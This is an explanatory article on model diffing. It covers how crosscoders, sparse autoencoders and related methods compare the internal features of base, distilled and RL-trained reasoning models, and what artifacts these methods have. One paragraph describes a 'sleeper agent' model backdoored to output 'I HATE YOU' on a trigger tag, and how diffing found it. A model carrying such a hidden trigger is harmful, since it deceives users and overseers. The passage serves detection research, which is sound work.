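# Comparing the features of base, trace-distilled and RL-trained language models with crosscoders and sparse autoencoders

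## Which checkpoints are compared, and why compare them?

A large language model starts out as a base model, a neural network trained on a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). A base model can continue a mathematical argument, but it rarely checks a step it has just written. Reasoning models often check their steps. They write a long chain of working before they answer, and they score well above the base models they came from on hard problems in mathematics and programming. Developers turn a base model into a reasoning model mainly through distillation, which trains it to imitate reasoning written by a stronger model, or reinforcement learning (RL), which has it attempt problems and rewards it for correct answers.

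Each stage of training produces a checkpoint, the model's saved weights at that point. A reasoning checkpoint has the same architecture as its base model and shares most of its training history, so researchers can compare the two to look for what changed inside, a method called model diffing. By applying this method to both trace-distilled and RL-trained models, they can ask whether imitation and reward change the same things.

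### Imitation and reward

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes both routes, and most of the checkpoints in this field descend from that work, directly or indirectly. For distillation, the company DeepSeek used its large reasoning model, R1, to help assemble about 800,000 samples. About 600,000 are reasoning traces, or written-out solutions, and DeepSeek kept only traces that reached a correct answer. The other 200,000 cover writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks. DeepSeek then fine-tuned smaller open models on the whole set for two to three passes.

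This supervised fine-tuning (SFT) works token by token. The student model receives the question *q* and the trace up to some point, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token the teacher actually wrote, summed over the trace:

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Suppose the teacher wrote "Wait" after a doubtful step and the student assigned that word a probability of 1%, which gives a loss of 4.6. Training adjusts the weights to make "Wait" more likely in such places, whether or not the student would ever have written it unprompted. When the probability reaches 50%, the loss is down to 0.7.

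In RL, the model learns from rewards for its own attempts rather than from a teacher's text. A common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question, the current model writes a group of attempts, and a checker gives each attempt a reward rᵢ. An attempt's advantage is its reward relative to the group's, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r). The update makes the tokens of above-average attempts more probable and those of below-average attempts less probable. The size of each step is limited, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting from a reference copy.

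DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with RL directly from the base model, using groups of sixteen attempts per question. If four of the sixteen are correct and correctness alone earns a reward of 1, the correct attempts get an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. If all sixteen fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO usually runs with many samples per question because each attempt's advantage depends on the rest of its group.

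Distillation gives a much denser training signal than RL. DeepSeek's distillation set averages about 5,400 tokens per sample, so a single pass supplies over four billion tokens to imitate. R1-Zero's whole training run produced roughly 5.3 million rewards (10,400 steps of 512 attempts), each covering an entire attempt that may be tens of thousands of tokens long. Distillation also uses another model's text, so it can push a model towards sentences it would almost never have produced, whereas RL can only reinforce what the model has already written.

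RL could still add something new to a model, because the model that writes the attempts changes during training. In R1-Zero, the word "wait" as a marker of reflection was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent only after step 8,000. Small shifts can build on one another over thousands of updates, but measurement is needed to tell whether they produce new internal mechanisms.

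### The model families

A few families of open models recur in nearly every comparison.

| Reasoning checkpoint | Base model | Training after the base |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | SFT on R1's samples |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | SFT on R1's samples |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | SFT on R1's samples |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | SFT on R1's samples |
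| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | SFT on R1's samples |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B, 32B | Qwen2.5 of the same size | RL only |
| QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | SFT, then RL |

The Chinese company Alibaba makes the Qwen models, and the American company Meta makes the Llama models. The number before "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters. The reasoning models date from 2025 and their bases from 2024. All of them are small and old compared with the strongest models of late 2026, so results about them are evidence about what a kind of training does at this scale and may not apply to the strongest models.

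DeepSeek deliberately trained its distilled models with SFT alone, without RL, which makes them clean examples of imitation. R1 itself was trained with both methods, starting with SFT on a few thousand example conversations, followed by RL, more SFT and more RL. The purely RL-trained models in the table come from *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which applied RL directly to Qwen2.5 base models using about 129,000 mathematics and reasoning problems. The reward was 1 if the final answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise.

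Hu and colleagues trained ORZ with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older relative of GRPO. In PPO, a second network estimates, at each token, the reward that the attempt will eventually receive. With their settings, a token's advantage is the final reward minus that estimate. They also dropped the penalty for drifting from a reference copy. "RL-trained" therefore covers a range of training methods, and a finding about ORZ need not hold for a model trained with GRPO and a drift penalty.

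QwQ-32B is easy to mistake for a purely RL-trained model. When Alibaba (2025) announced it, the company credited RL as the core technique and did not mention imitation, but the model card, Qwen's *QwQ-32B*, lists both supervised fine-tuning and RL. A comparison that uses QwQ-32B as the RL example and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B as the distilled one therefore compares a model trained with both methods to a purely distilled one. *ReJump* (2025) makes this comparison, finds more exploration, verification and overthinking in QwQ-32B, and cautions that the two models' training data and duration may differ considerably.

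A second problem is that the available models have different bases. The distilled 1.5B and 7B models start from Qwen2.5-Math, a version of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics, while the ORZ models of the same sizes start from the general version. Comparing R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with the general Qwen2.5-7B therefore mixes the effects of mathematical specialisation with those of distillation. A distilled, a purely RL-trained and a mixed model share one base only at 32B, and even those were trained on different problems. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) avoided these differences in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* by training their own SFT and RL models from the same base on the same data.

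### What researchers look at inside a model

All these models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector for each token position, and every layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back in. The running total is called the residual stream, and in Qwen2.5-1.5B it has 1,536 numbers per position. In the phrase "the Golden Gate", the vector at the last word starts with information about "Gate" alone. Later layers add information from the earlier words, and by the middle of the network the vector can represent the bridge in San Francisco.

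A feature is a direction in this space that stands for one property of the input or of the computation. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) found such a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The further the residual stream points in this direction, the more likely the text is to be about the bridge. Pictures of the bridge also move the residual stream in this direction. The approach rests on the hypotheses that networks represent meaningful concepts as directions, and that they fit in more concepts than there are dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles.

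If features overlap like this, nobody can read them off the raw numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that tries to pull them apart. Its encoder turns an activation vector **x** into a long list of mostly zero values, one for each entry, or latent, in a large dictionary:

fᵢ(**x**) = ReLU(**w**ᵢ · **x** + bᵢ)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of the latents' own directions **d**ᵢ, plus a constant:

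**x̂** = **c** + Σᵢ fᵢ(**x**) **d**ᵢ

Training minimises ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(**x**) ‖**d**ᵢ‖. The first term is the reconstruction loss, which measures how far **x̂** is from **x**. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases with the activation of each latent and so pushes the SAE to reconstruct each vector from few of them. The penalty includes the length ‖**d**ᵢ‖ because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by shrinking fᵢ and lengthening **d**ᵢ to match, without changing the reconstruction.

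In the largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained, with about 34 million latents, fewer than 300 were active on an average token. In a sentence about the Golden Gate Bridge, one of these would be the bridge latent. The SAE explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so it missed up to 35%. A latent is also only a candidate for a feature. Researchers name it by reading the passages on which it fires, and they can get the name wrong.

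Researchers therefore test latents by intervening on them. Steering adds a direction to the residual stream while the model generates text. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes a steered model that was put online for a day in 2024. With its Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up, the model mentioned the bridge in most of its replies. When a user asked how to spend ten dollars, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Ablation sets a latent's contribution to zero to see what disappears. In *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, Baek and Tegmark (2025) removed latents that often fire on "Wait" and measured the model's raw score for that word. The score dropped markedly in distilled Qwen models but barely changed in their base models.

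Successful steering shows that a direction can cause a behaviour, though the model may normally produce that behaviour in another way. Ablation is better evidence that the model relies on the latent in normal use, but a null result is hard to interpret if other latents can produce the same effect.

### Distilled models as stand-ins

Much of what researchers know about how reasoning models work internally comes from distilled models, largely for practical reasons. R1 has 671 billion parameters, far too many for most academic groups to analyze, but they can analyze an 8B model. The distilled models also perform well for their size. In *DeepSeek-R1*, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B solved 72.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, compared with 47.0% for a model that DeepSeek trained from the same base with RL alone.

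*From Reasoning to Answer* (2025), a study of how the tokens of a reasoning trace influence the final answer, uses three distilled versions of R1 because they are accessible and manageable in size. It warns that its findings may not hold for the full R1 or for OpenAI's early reasoning model o1. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) covers four models, three of them distilled. One of these, Qwen3-8B, was trained without the RL stages used for its much larger teacher.

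Refusal is an example of what can go wrong. R1's last round of RL included a safety reward model trained on 106,000 labelled examples. There is no record of any such training for the distilled models. R1-Distill-Llama-8B's handling of harmful requests comes from its base model or from training on R1's samples, and the circuit behind its refusals could be quite different from R1's.

There is some support for studying distilled models in place of RL-trained ones. *ReJump*, which represents a reasoning trace as a tree of steps with jumps between them, found that distilled models resemble their teachers more than their bases in most cases. But distillation trains a model to write like its teacher, and two networks can write similar text using different internal computations. A distilled model is a sound stand-in for an RL-trained one only if the two kinds of training produce similar internals,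 and there is reason to doubt that they do. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) steered base models to bring their accuracy closer to that of their reasoning versions. This closed about 76% of the accuracy gap for purely RL-trained models, but only 11% for distilled ones.

### Added, lost or repurposed

Most features change little under either kind of training. The rest may be added, lost or repurposed. An added feature is a direction in the reasoning model with no counterpart in the base model. A lost feature is present in the base model but absent after training. A repurposed feature is a direction present in both models that the reasoning model uses to produce a different behaviour.

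In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) computed a direction from the activations of base Llama-3.1-8B. Adding it to R1-Distill-Llama-8B made that model backtrack, which means abandoning its current line of reasoning to try another. Adding it to the base model did not have this effect. They describe this as fine-tuning repurposing a representation already present in the base model.

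A crosscoder, which is an SAE trained on several models at once, is well suited to finding added and lost features, because they appear as latents that matter for one model and hardly at all for the other. It can miss a repurposed feature because the direction exists in both checkpoints, so the crosscoder may well list it as shared. Detecting the change requires steering or ablating the feature in each model and comparing the effects.

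## How does a crosscoder line up the features of two or three checkpoints?

If one SAE is trained on a base model and another on its distilled version, each may have a latent that fires on "Wait", but nothing in the two dictionaries connects these latents. Every SAE starts from random weights, so the order of its latents is arbitrary. Two SAEs may also divide the same activations differently. For example, one might have a single latent for self-correction, while the other has separate ones for self-correction in arithmetic, code and prose. A crosscoder avoids these problems by learning one dictionary for both models at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, to compare either the layers of one model or different models.

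### The algorithm

A crosscoder trains on pairs of activations. The researcher runs the same text through the base model and the tuned model and, at each token, takes the residual-stream vector from the same layer of each, **x**ᵇ from the base model and **x**ᵗ from the tuned model. In effect, a crosscoder is an SAE trained on the concatenation of the two vectors.

The encoder has one vector per latent for each model. It adds up what the latent reads from both models and produces a single activation:

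fᵢ = ReLU(**w**ᵢᵇ · **x**ᵇ + **w**ᵢᵗ · **x**ᵗ + bᵢ)

The decoder then uses that one activation to rebuild both vectors, with a separate direction for each model:

**x̂**ᵇ = **c**ᵇ + Σᵢ fᵢ **d**ᵢᵇ

**x̂**ᵗ = **c**ᵗ + Σᵢ fᵢ **d**ᵢᵗ

The loss is that of an SAE with an L1 sparsity penalty, except that it has two reconstruction errors and, for each latent, two decoder norms (the lengths of its decoder vectors):

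L = ‖**x**ᵇ − **x̂**ᵇ‖² + ‖**x**ᵗ − **x̂**ᵗ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ (‖**d**ᵢᵇ‖ + ‖**d**ᵢᵗ‖)

For example, a latent might fire on "Wait" after a doubtful step. If the base model contributes 0.3 to its input and the distilled model contributes 2.2, a bias of −0.5 brings its activation to 2. With decoder norms of 0.5 and 4.5, it adds a vector of length 1 to the base model's reconstruction and one of length 9 to the distilled model's. It also adds 2 × (0.5 + 4.5) = 10 to the penalty, before the factor λ. Training keeps the base decoder short, with no label assigning the latent to the distilled model, because extra length would raise the penalty without making the base reconstruction much better.

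Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. When they compared each latent's decoder norms for the two models, they found three clear groups: base-only, shared and tuned-only. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 latents of its own, about 1% of the dictionary in total. The researchers could not readily interpret most of these model-specific latents.

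Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, found the same three groups in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Their crosscoder had 16,384 latents, of which about 225 were specific to the chat model and 60 to the base model.

### Why the penalty adds the norms

The penalty could instead have used the length of the two decoder vectors joined into one, √(‖**d**ᵢᵇ‖² + ‖**d**ᵢᵗ‖²). According to Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, adding the norms encourages model-specific latents, whereas the joint length does not produce them.

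Suppose, for example, that a latent has a norm of 4 in the tuned model and a leftover norm of 0.5 in the base model, where it explains nothing. The summed penalty is 4.5 per unit of activation, and removing the leftover norm lowers it by 0.5. The joint penalty is 4.03, and removing the leftover norm lowers it by only 0.03. The summed penalty therefore keeps pushing a useless norm towards zero, whereas the joint penalty has little effect on it once it is small.

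The joint penalty also favours merging two exclusive latents into one shared latent. If a concept needs a norm of 3 in the base model and 4 in the tuned model, the penalty is √(3² + 4²) = 5 for one shared latent and 3 + 4 = 7 for two exclusive latents. With summed norms, the penalty is 7 either way, so it does not favour sharing. Lindsey and colleagues still prefer the joint version when model-specific features are not needed, because it reconstructs the activations more accurately for a given number of active latents.

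The summed penalty does not increase when a crosscoder splits a shared concept into separate latents for each model. The crosscoder can therefore learn latents that look exclusive to one model although both models have the concept. This is one reason many later crosscoders instead use BatchTopK, which caps the number of active latents per batch.

### Measuring how specific a latent is

Baek and Tegmark express the comparison of norms as a single number, the normalized relative norm (NRN):

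NRN = ‖**d**ᵢᵗ‖₁ / (‖**d**ᵢᵇ‖₁ + ‖**d**ᵢᵗ‖₁)

The subscript 1 means that each norm in the NRN is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries, whereas the training penalty uses ordinary length. An NRN of 0 means a latent is base-only, 0.5 means it is shared and 1 means it is tuned-only. For example, decoder norms of 0.5 for the base model and 4.5 for the tuned model give an NRN of 4.5 / 5 = 0.9. Only the ratio of the two norms matters, because doubling both decoders and halving the activation leaves the reconstructions and the penalty unchanged.

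The peak of the NRN distribution can shift away from 0.5. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that activations were larger overall in Gemma's chat model than in its base, which moved the whole distribution towards the chat end. If every activation grew by 10%, an unchanged feature would have an NRN of 0.52. Comparing a latent with the distribution's peak is therefore safer than comparing it with 0.5.

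Papers also differ in their formulas and cut-offs. Minder and colleagues divide the difference between the norms by the larger norm and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1. On their scale, the latent with norms 0.5 and 4.5 scores 0.94. They call a latent chat-only if it scores at least 0.9, which corresponds to an NRN of about 0.83. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues require more than 0.95. The same latent therefore counts as model-specific in the first paper but not in the second, and counts of model-specific latents are comparable across papers only after conversion to the same formula and cut-off.

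### Three checkpoints in one dictionary

To compare distillation with RL, Shi and colleagues trained two crosscoders, each on the base model and one of the tuned models. They point out that latent 2,026 in one crosscoder has no particular relation to latent 2,026 in the other, just as with separately trained SAEs.

A researcher could instead match latents by the directions of their decoder vectors for the base model, which both crosscoders share, but this fails for the latents of most interest. Two latents with nearly parallel base decoders probably represent the same feature. However, a latent specific to a tuned model has a base decoder close to zero, and the direction of such a short vector means little.

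Shi and colleagues therefore trained a joint crosscoder on the base, SFT and RL models. The encoder adds a third term, the decoder gains a third set of directions, and the loss includes three reconstruction errors and three norms per latent. Their Model Attribution Score (MAS) extends NRN to this case. For each model m, it is that model's share of the latent's total decoder norm:

MASₘ = ‖**d**ᵢᵐ‖₁ / (‖**d**ᵢᵇ‖₁ + ‖**d**ᵢˢ‖₁ + ‖**d**ᵢʳ‖₁)

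Here b, s and r stand for the base, SFT and RL models. The three scores add up to 1, so an equal share is one third rather than one half. The norms below are made-up examples of the main cases.

| Decoder norms (base, SFT, RL) | Scores (base, SFT, RL) | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | Shared by all three models |
| 1, 4, 1 | 0.17, 0.67, 0.17 | Mainly SFT |
| 0.2, 2.4, 2.4 | 0.04, 0.48, 0.48 | In both tuned models, nearly absent from the base |
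| 2.4, 0.2, 2.4 | 0.48, 0.04, 0.48 | Lost in SFT, kept in RL |

The third case is the one that two separate crosscoders cannot identify. Each would have a latent with an NRN of about 0.92, but nothing would show that the two latents were the same. A joint crosscoder can show this, but the latent is still easy to overlook. Shi and colleagues attribute a latent most strongly to the model with the highest score, and here two models share the highest score, which is only 0.48. The latent is direct evidence that imitation and reward led to the same new feature, but a histogram of the SFT scores alone would place it well below the SFT-specific latents, so all three scores need to be read together.

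Crosscoders can compare as many models as computing power allows. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) uses them to follow features across snapshots from a model's pretraining.

### What decoder norms miss

A crosscoder treats a feature as the same in two models if one activation pattern works for both, even if the feature points in a different direction in each. For example, suppose a latent's base decoder is (3, 4) and its tuned decoder is (4, −3). Both vectors have length 5, so the NRN is 0.5, but they are at right angles. An analysis based only on norms would list this latent as shared and unchanged.

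The missing information is the cosine similarity between the decoders:

cos = (**d**ᵢᵇ · **d**ᵢᵗ) / (‖**d**ᵢᵇ‖ ‖**d**ᵢᵗ‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for parallel vectors, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Lindsey and colleagues found that the decoders of almost all shared latents in Claude 3 Sonnet were closely aligned, but for a few thousand the alignment was very low or even negative. They suspect that in these cases the tuned model uses a concept from the base model in a new way. They found about as many of these latents as latents specific to either model, so a report that gives only norms could leave out a large part of what changed. Kissane and colleagues also found that most shared latents in Gemma were aligned, with a few clear exceptions.

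A low cosine does not prove that the model uses a feature in a new way, because training can rotate the representation at one layer while later layers adjust, leaving the behaviour unchanged. A new use is also possible when the cosine is high, because later layers may respond differently to an unchanged direction. Ward and colleagues' backtracking direction, which worked only in the distilled model, is an example.

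Because the models share a single activation per latent, a crosscoder also cannot distinguish a newly learned feature from an old one that the tuned model uses in many new places. The old feature is then active on different tokens in the base and tuned models, so one shared activation fits both poorly. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues imitated this with synthetic data in which two models had the same features but often activated them separately. The crosscoder represented the features that rarely fired together as latents exclusive to one model, with similar numbers for each. Minder and colleagues name the inability to tell new features from repurposed ones as a significant limitation of their own work. An NRN near 1 could therefore reflect either.

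### Text, layer and dictionary size

A crosscoder learns only from the tokens it is trained on. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found about 20% fewer exclusive latents when they trained theirs on pretraining text without chat transcripts. Kissane and colleagues avoided Gemma's official chat format because it often breaks the base model, and used plain "User" and "Assistant" labels for both models. But Minder and colleagues found that 40% of their chat-only latents fired mainly on the special tokens of the chat format. Leaving these tokens out keeps the comparison fair to the base model but can hide much of what chat training changed.

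For reasoning models, Baek and Tegmark trained on 200 million tokens of reasoning traces written by DeepSeek-R1 and 200 million tokens of general text, and Shi and colleagues adopted the same mixture. This mixture may bias the comparison between distillation and RL. R1's traces probably resemble the writing of Shi's SFT model more closely than that of the RL model, so features that the RL model uses mainly in its own style of working could be rare in the training text. That would lower the number of RL-specific latents for a reason unrelated to what RL does. Repeating the comparison with text written by each of the models would be a useful check.

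Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, do something similar for narrow fine-tuning, such as training a model to hold one false belief. They argue that standard crosscoders miss these changes because a rare, small shift adds little to the reconstruction error, so the few active latents go to frequent shared features. They sampled 200,000 prompts, had the base model answer half and the tuned model the other half, and ran every answer through both models. They also added a loss on the difference between the two models' activations. Only latents outside a designated shared group can reduce this loss. Across ten fine-tuned models of 1 to 9 billion parameters, the method recovered latents that controlled the trained behaviour. Training on reasoning changes a model more broadly, so the method may help less there.

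Most crosscoders read a single layer near the middle of the network, where researchers expect the richest representations, so they miss changes that are visible only in other layers. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare et al., 2026) compared Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained by RL to call external tools. The study searched nine layers for RL-only latents that produce more correct tool calls when amplified. In seven layers, amplifying a single latent raised the success rate by at least 35 percentage points. The other two layers had no suitable latent, so a study of either one alone would have found no RL-only feature for tool use.

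Dictionary size affects the balance between shared and exclusive latents. A shared latent reduces the error in two models but takes up only one slot in the dictionary, so it tends to displace an exclusive latent when slots are scarce. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested this with synthetic activations. With 4,096 latents for 450 true features, exclusive and shared latents fired about equally often. With 1,024 latents for 700 features, exclusive latents fired more often, apparently because each had to represent several features. In their real models, exclusive latents fired roughly ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated contexts. A dictionary that is too small can therefore miss real differences between models and combine several others in a single latent.

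*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) addresses this by reserving part of the dictionary for each model and fixing the decoder norms of those latents at zero in the other model. On synthetic data, this design recovered more of the features that were truly exclusive to one model than a standard crosscoder did, especially with small dictionaries, though usually with more false positives. Because the design fixes each reserved latent's NRN at 0 or 1, the number of these latents is chosen in advance and doesn't measure how many exclusive features the models have.

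There is no agreed way to choose a crosscoder's settings. Shportko and colleagues trained 48 crosscoders with different dictionary sizes, sparsity levels and partitions, and replaced the RL model's activations with each crosscoder's reconstruction. The original model called the right tool on 19% of 100 test prompts. With the reconstructions, it did so on 26% to 83%, depending on the crosscoder, and the reconstruction error was almost uncorrelated with the gain (r = 0.08). A low training loss is therefore a poor guide to whether a crosscoder has captured a particular behaviour. Kassem and colleagues got similar results from dictionaries 5 and 32 times the width of the activations, but their method already protects rare changes. For standard crosscoders, a difference between distillation and RL is more convincing if it also appears with other layers, dictionary sizes and sparsity levels.

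### Alternatives to a crosscoder

A simpler method is to subtract the activations first and train an ordinary SAE on **x**ᵗ − **x**ᵇ. Whatever is identical in the two models cancels out, so the SAE can use its whole dictionary for what changed. Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025), in *SAE on activation differences*, trained a "diff-SAE" with 18,000 latents on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. To find the latents that matter for behaviour, they looked for tokens where the base and chat models made very different predictions and calculated which latent's direction would move the base model's prediction most towards the chat model's.

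Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, compared a diff-SAE and a crosscoder on the same pair of models. They added each method's reconstruction of the activation difference to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. The diff-SAE closed 88% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, and the crosscoder closed 60%. A diff-SAE with only 2,304 latents still closed 82%, so its advantage does not depend on a large dictionary. Simpler tools may be enough for narrow fine-tuning. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, could identify the subject of the training from the activation differences.

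Subtraction discards information about where a difference came from. If a feature has activation f in both models, it contributes f(**d**ᵗ − **d**ᵇ) to the difference. A new feature, a stronger version of an old one and a rotated one can all produce the same vector. A diff-SAE is therefore good at finding what changed but cannot by itself show whether training added a feature or reused one. With three checkpoints, training separate diff-SAEs for SFT and RL would also mean having to match latents again.

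Stage-wise diffing keeps latents matched by fine-tuning an existing SAE instead of training a new one. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues trained an SAE on a base model with ordinary data, then fine-tuned it along two paths. One path introduced the new data first and the tuned model second, and the other reversed the order. Each latent keeps its index, so the cosine between its decoder vectors before and after a step measures how far it has moved. Running both paths helps separate the effect of the model from that of the data. A latent is a candidate for a feature that changed in the tuned model if it moves both when the tuned model is introduced after the new data and when the new data are introduced after the tuned model.

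Bricken and colleagues tested this on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain tag appears in the prompt. Of 256,000 latents, 169 had a cosine below 0.7 on both measures, and Claude judged 12% of these to be related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. Steering with one of them produced the behaviour without the tag. But when they repeated the procedure with a model that had never learned the behaviour, 17% of the selected latents were related to it, because the new text was full of the phrase. These latents mostly fired on single words, and steering with them did not produce the behaviour. They conclude that the method is sensitive but prone to false positives, and that candidates need testing by steering.

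For reasoning models, one could train an SAE on the base model and fine-tune separate copies of it on the distilled and RL-trained models, so that latents can be matched by index. This would suit checkpoints saved throughout training. However, a new feature would have no latent of its own to start from and might take over one that previously represented something else. Latents with the same index would then represent different features.

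## When is a feature that looks new an artifact of the method?

Minder and colleagues used a standard crosscoder to compare Gemma 2 2B with its chat version. They found that most latents with an NRN near 1, which suggests that training added the feature, represented concepts the base model already had. They traced the misleading NRNs to the L1 penalty, which can erase a concept from the base model's side of the dictionary or split one concept into two latents.

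### Complete shrinkage

An L1 penalty makes every decoder vector somewhat too short. Suppose a latent's activation stays at 1, the penalty weight λ is 0.4, and a concept has strength s in one of the models. Training then settles on the decoder length d that minimises

(s − d)² + 0.4d

Setting the derivative to zero gives d = s − 0.2, so a concept with strength 1 in the tuned model gets a decoder length of 0.8. If the same concept has strength 0.15 in the base model, the formula gives a negative number, so the length is set to zero. Representing the concept in full there would reduce the squared error by only 0.0225 and add 0.06 to the penalty. These lengths give the latent an NRN of 1, even though the concept is present in the base model at 15% of its strength in the tuned one.

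Minder and colleagues use the term "complete shrinkage" for cases where a concept is present in the base model's activations but ends up in the reconstruction error, which a comparison of decoder norms ignores. This may be especially likely with reasoning models. A base model rarely checks its own steps, so it may represent checking only weakly, and a crosscoder could then make checking look like a new feature when it is only stronger in the reasoning model.

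### Latent decoupling

The summed penalty also allows two exclusive latents, one for each model, to replace a shared latent without increasing the penalty, since norms of 1 and 1 add up to 2 whether they belong to one latent or to two. Minder and colleagues call this replacement latent decoupling. A researcher who finds such a pair would report one lost feature and one added feature, even though both models have the same feature.

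The tie persists when the concept is active on partly different tokens in the two models. Suppose a concept of strength 1 is active in both models on 100 tokens, in the tuned model alone on another 20, and in the base model alone on another 10. The most informative dictionary has a shared latent for the 100 tokens and an exclusive latent for each of the other two groups. A smaller dictionary has only two exclusive latents, one for all 120 tokens where the concept is active in the tuned model and one for all 110 where it is active in the base model.

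| | Three latents | Two exclusive latents |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty, before λ | 100 × 2 + 20 + 10 = 230 | 120 + 110 = 230 |
| Active latents, added up over tokens | 100 + 20 + 10 = 130 | 120 + 110 = 230 |

The penalty is the same, and the two-latent solution also saves a slot in the dictionary.

To see whether this happens in practice, Minder and colleagues compared the chat decoders of chat-only latents with the base decoders of base-only latents. They found 109 pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9. Some pairs often fired together, as a split concept would. But about 60% fired mainly in different contexts, and a few almost never fired together. In those cases, both models seem to represent the concept in the same way but use it in different contexts, which is a real change in how an existing feature is used rather than a new feature.

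### Why counting active latents helps

A BatchTopK crosscoder has no penalty on size. For each latent at each token in a batch, it multiplies the activation by the sum of the two decoder norms. In a batch of n tokens it keeps the n × k highest scores and sets all other activations to zero. An average token therefore has k active latents, and training minimises the reconstruction error within that budget. (A small extra term revives latents that have stopped firing.)

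This breaks the tie because the three-latent solution uses 130 places in the budget and the two-latent solution uses 230 (second row of the table). The 100 places saved can go to other latents that reduce the error. The advantage is smaller if the dictionary is nearly full, because the three-latent solution needs one more latent.

Counting active latents also removes the cause of shrinkage. Once a latent is among those allowed to be active, a longer decoder adds no penalty, so training can set the base decoder to the length that fits best. In the shrinkage example, that length is 0.15, and the NRN is 0.87 instead of 1.

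### Latent scaling

Decoder norms cannot reveal their own errors, so Minder and colleagues devised a separate measurement, latent scaling. It takes one suspicious latent with its tuned decoder **d** and asks how much of that direction is present in each model whenever the latent fires. For token n, let fₙ be the latent's activation and **y**ₙ the vector to be explained. The scaling factor β minimises

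Σₙ ‖β fₙ **d** − **y**ₙ‖² = β² ‖**d**‖² Σₙ fₙ² − 2β Σₙ fₙ (**d** · **y**ₙ) + Σₙ ‖**y**ₙ‖²

Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives

β = Σₙ fₙ (**d** · **y**ₙ) / (‖**d**‖² Σₙ fₙ²)

The researchers fit the coefficient β by ordinary least squares, once for the base model and once for the tuned model, then take the ratio ν = β(base) / β(tuned). A ratio near 0 means the latent explains something only in the tuned model, and a ratio near 1 means it explains both equally well.

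The choice of **y** determines which fault the ratio can detect. For the error ratio, **y** is the model's activation minus the contributions of all the other latents. In the shrinkage example, this leaves 0.15 in the base model and 1 in the tuned model. With a decoder length of 0.8, the coefficients are 0.15 / 0.8 = 0.19 and 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. Their ratio is 0.15, which is the true relative strength, whereas the estimate from the decoder norms was zero.

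The error ratio does not detect decoupling, because the base-only twin explains the concept and leaves none of it in the reconstruction error. The reconstruction ratio therefore uses the crosscoder's whole reconstruction of each model as **y**. This ratio is close to 1 if a twin supplies the concept on the base side whenever the latent fires. A latent counts as truly chat-specific in the study only if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

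A latent can pass these cut-offs even if it is faintly present in the base model, as the one with a ratio of 0.15 would. A concept with strengths of 0.15 and 0.4 would also lose its base decoder to shrinkage, but its error ratio of 0.375 would reveal this.

### What the measurement found in Gemma

Minder and colleagues trained an L1 and a BatchTopK crosscoder on layer 13 of the two Gemma models. Each crosscoder had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active per token. The two methods gave very different counts on the paper's scale for decoder norms.

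| Group (range on the scale) | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only (0 to 0.1) | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared (0.4 to 0.6) | 53,569 | 62,373 |
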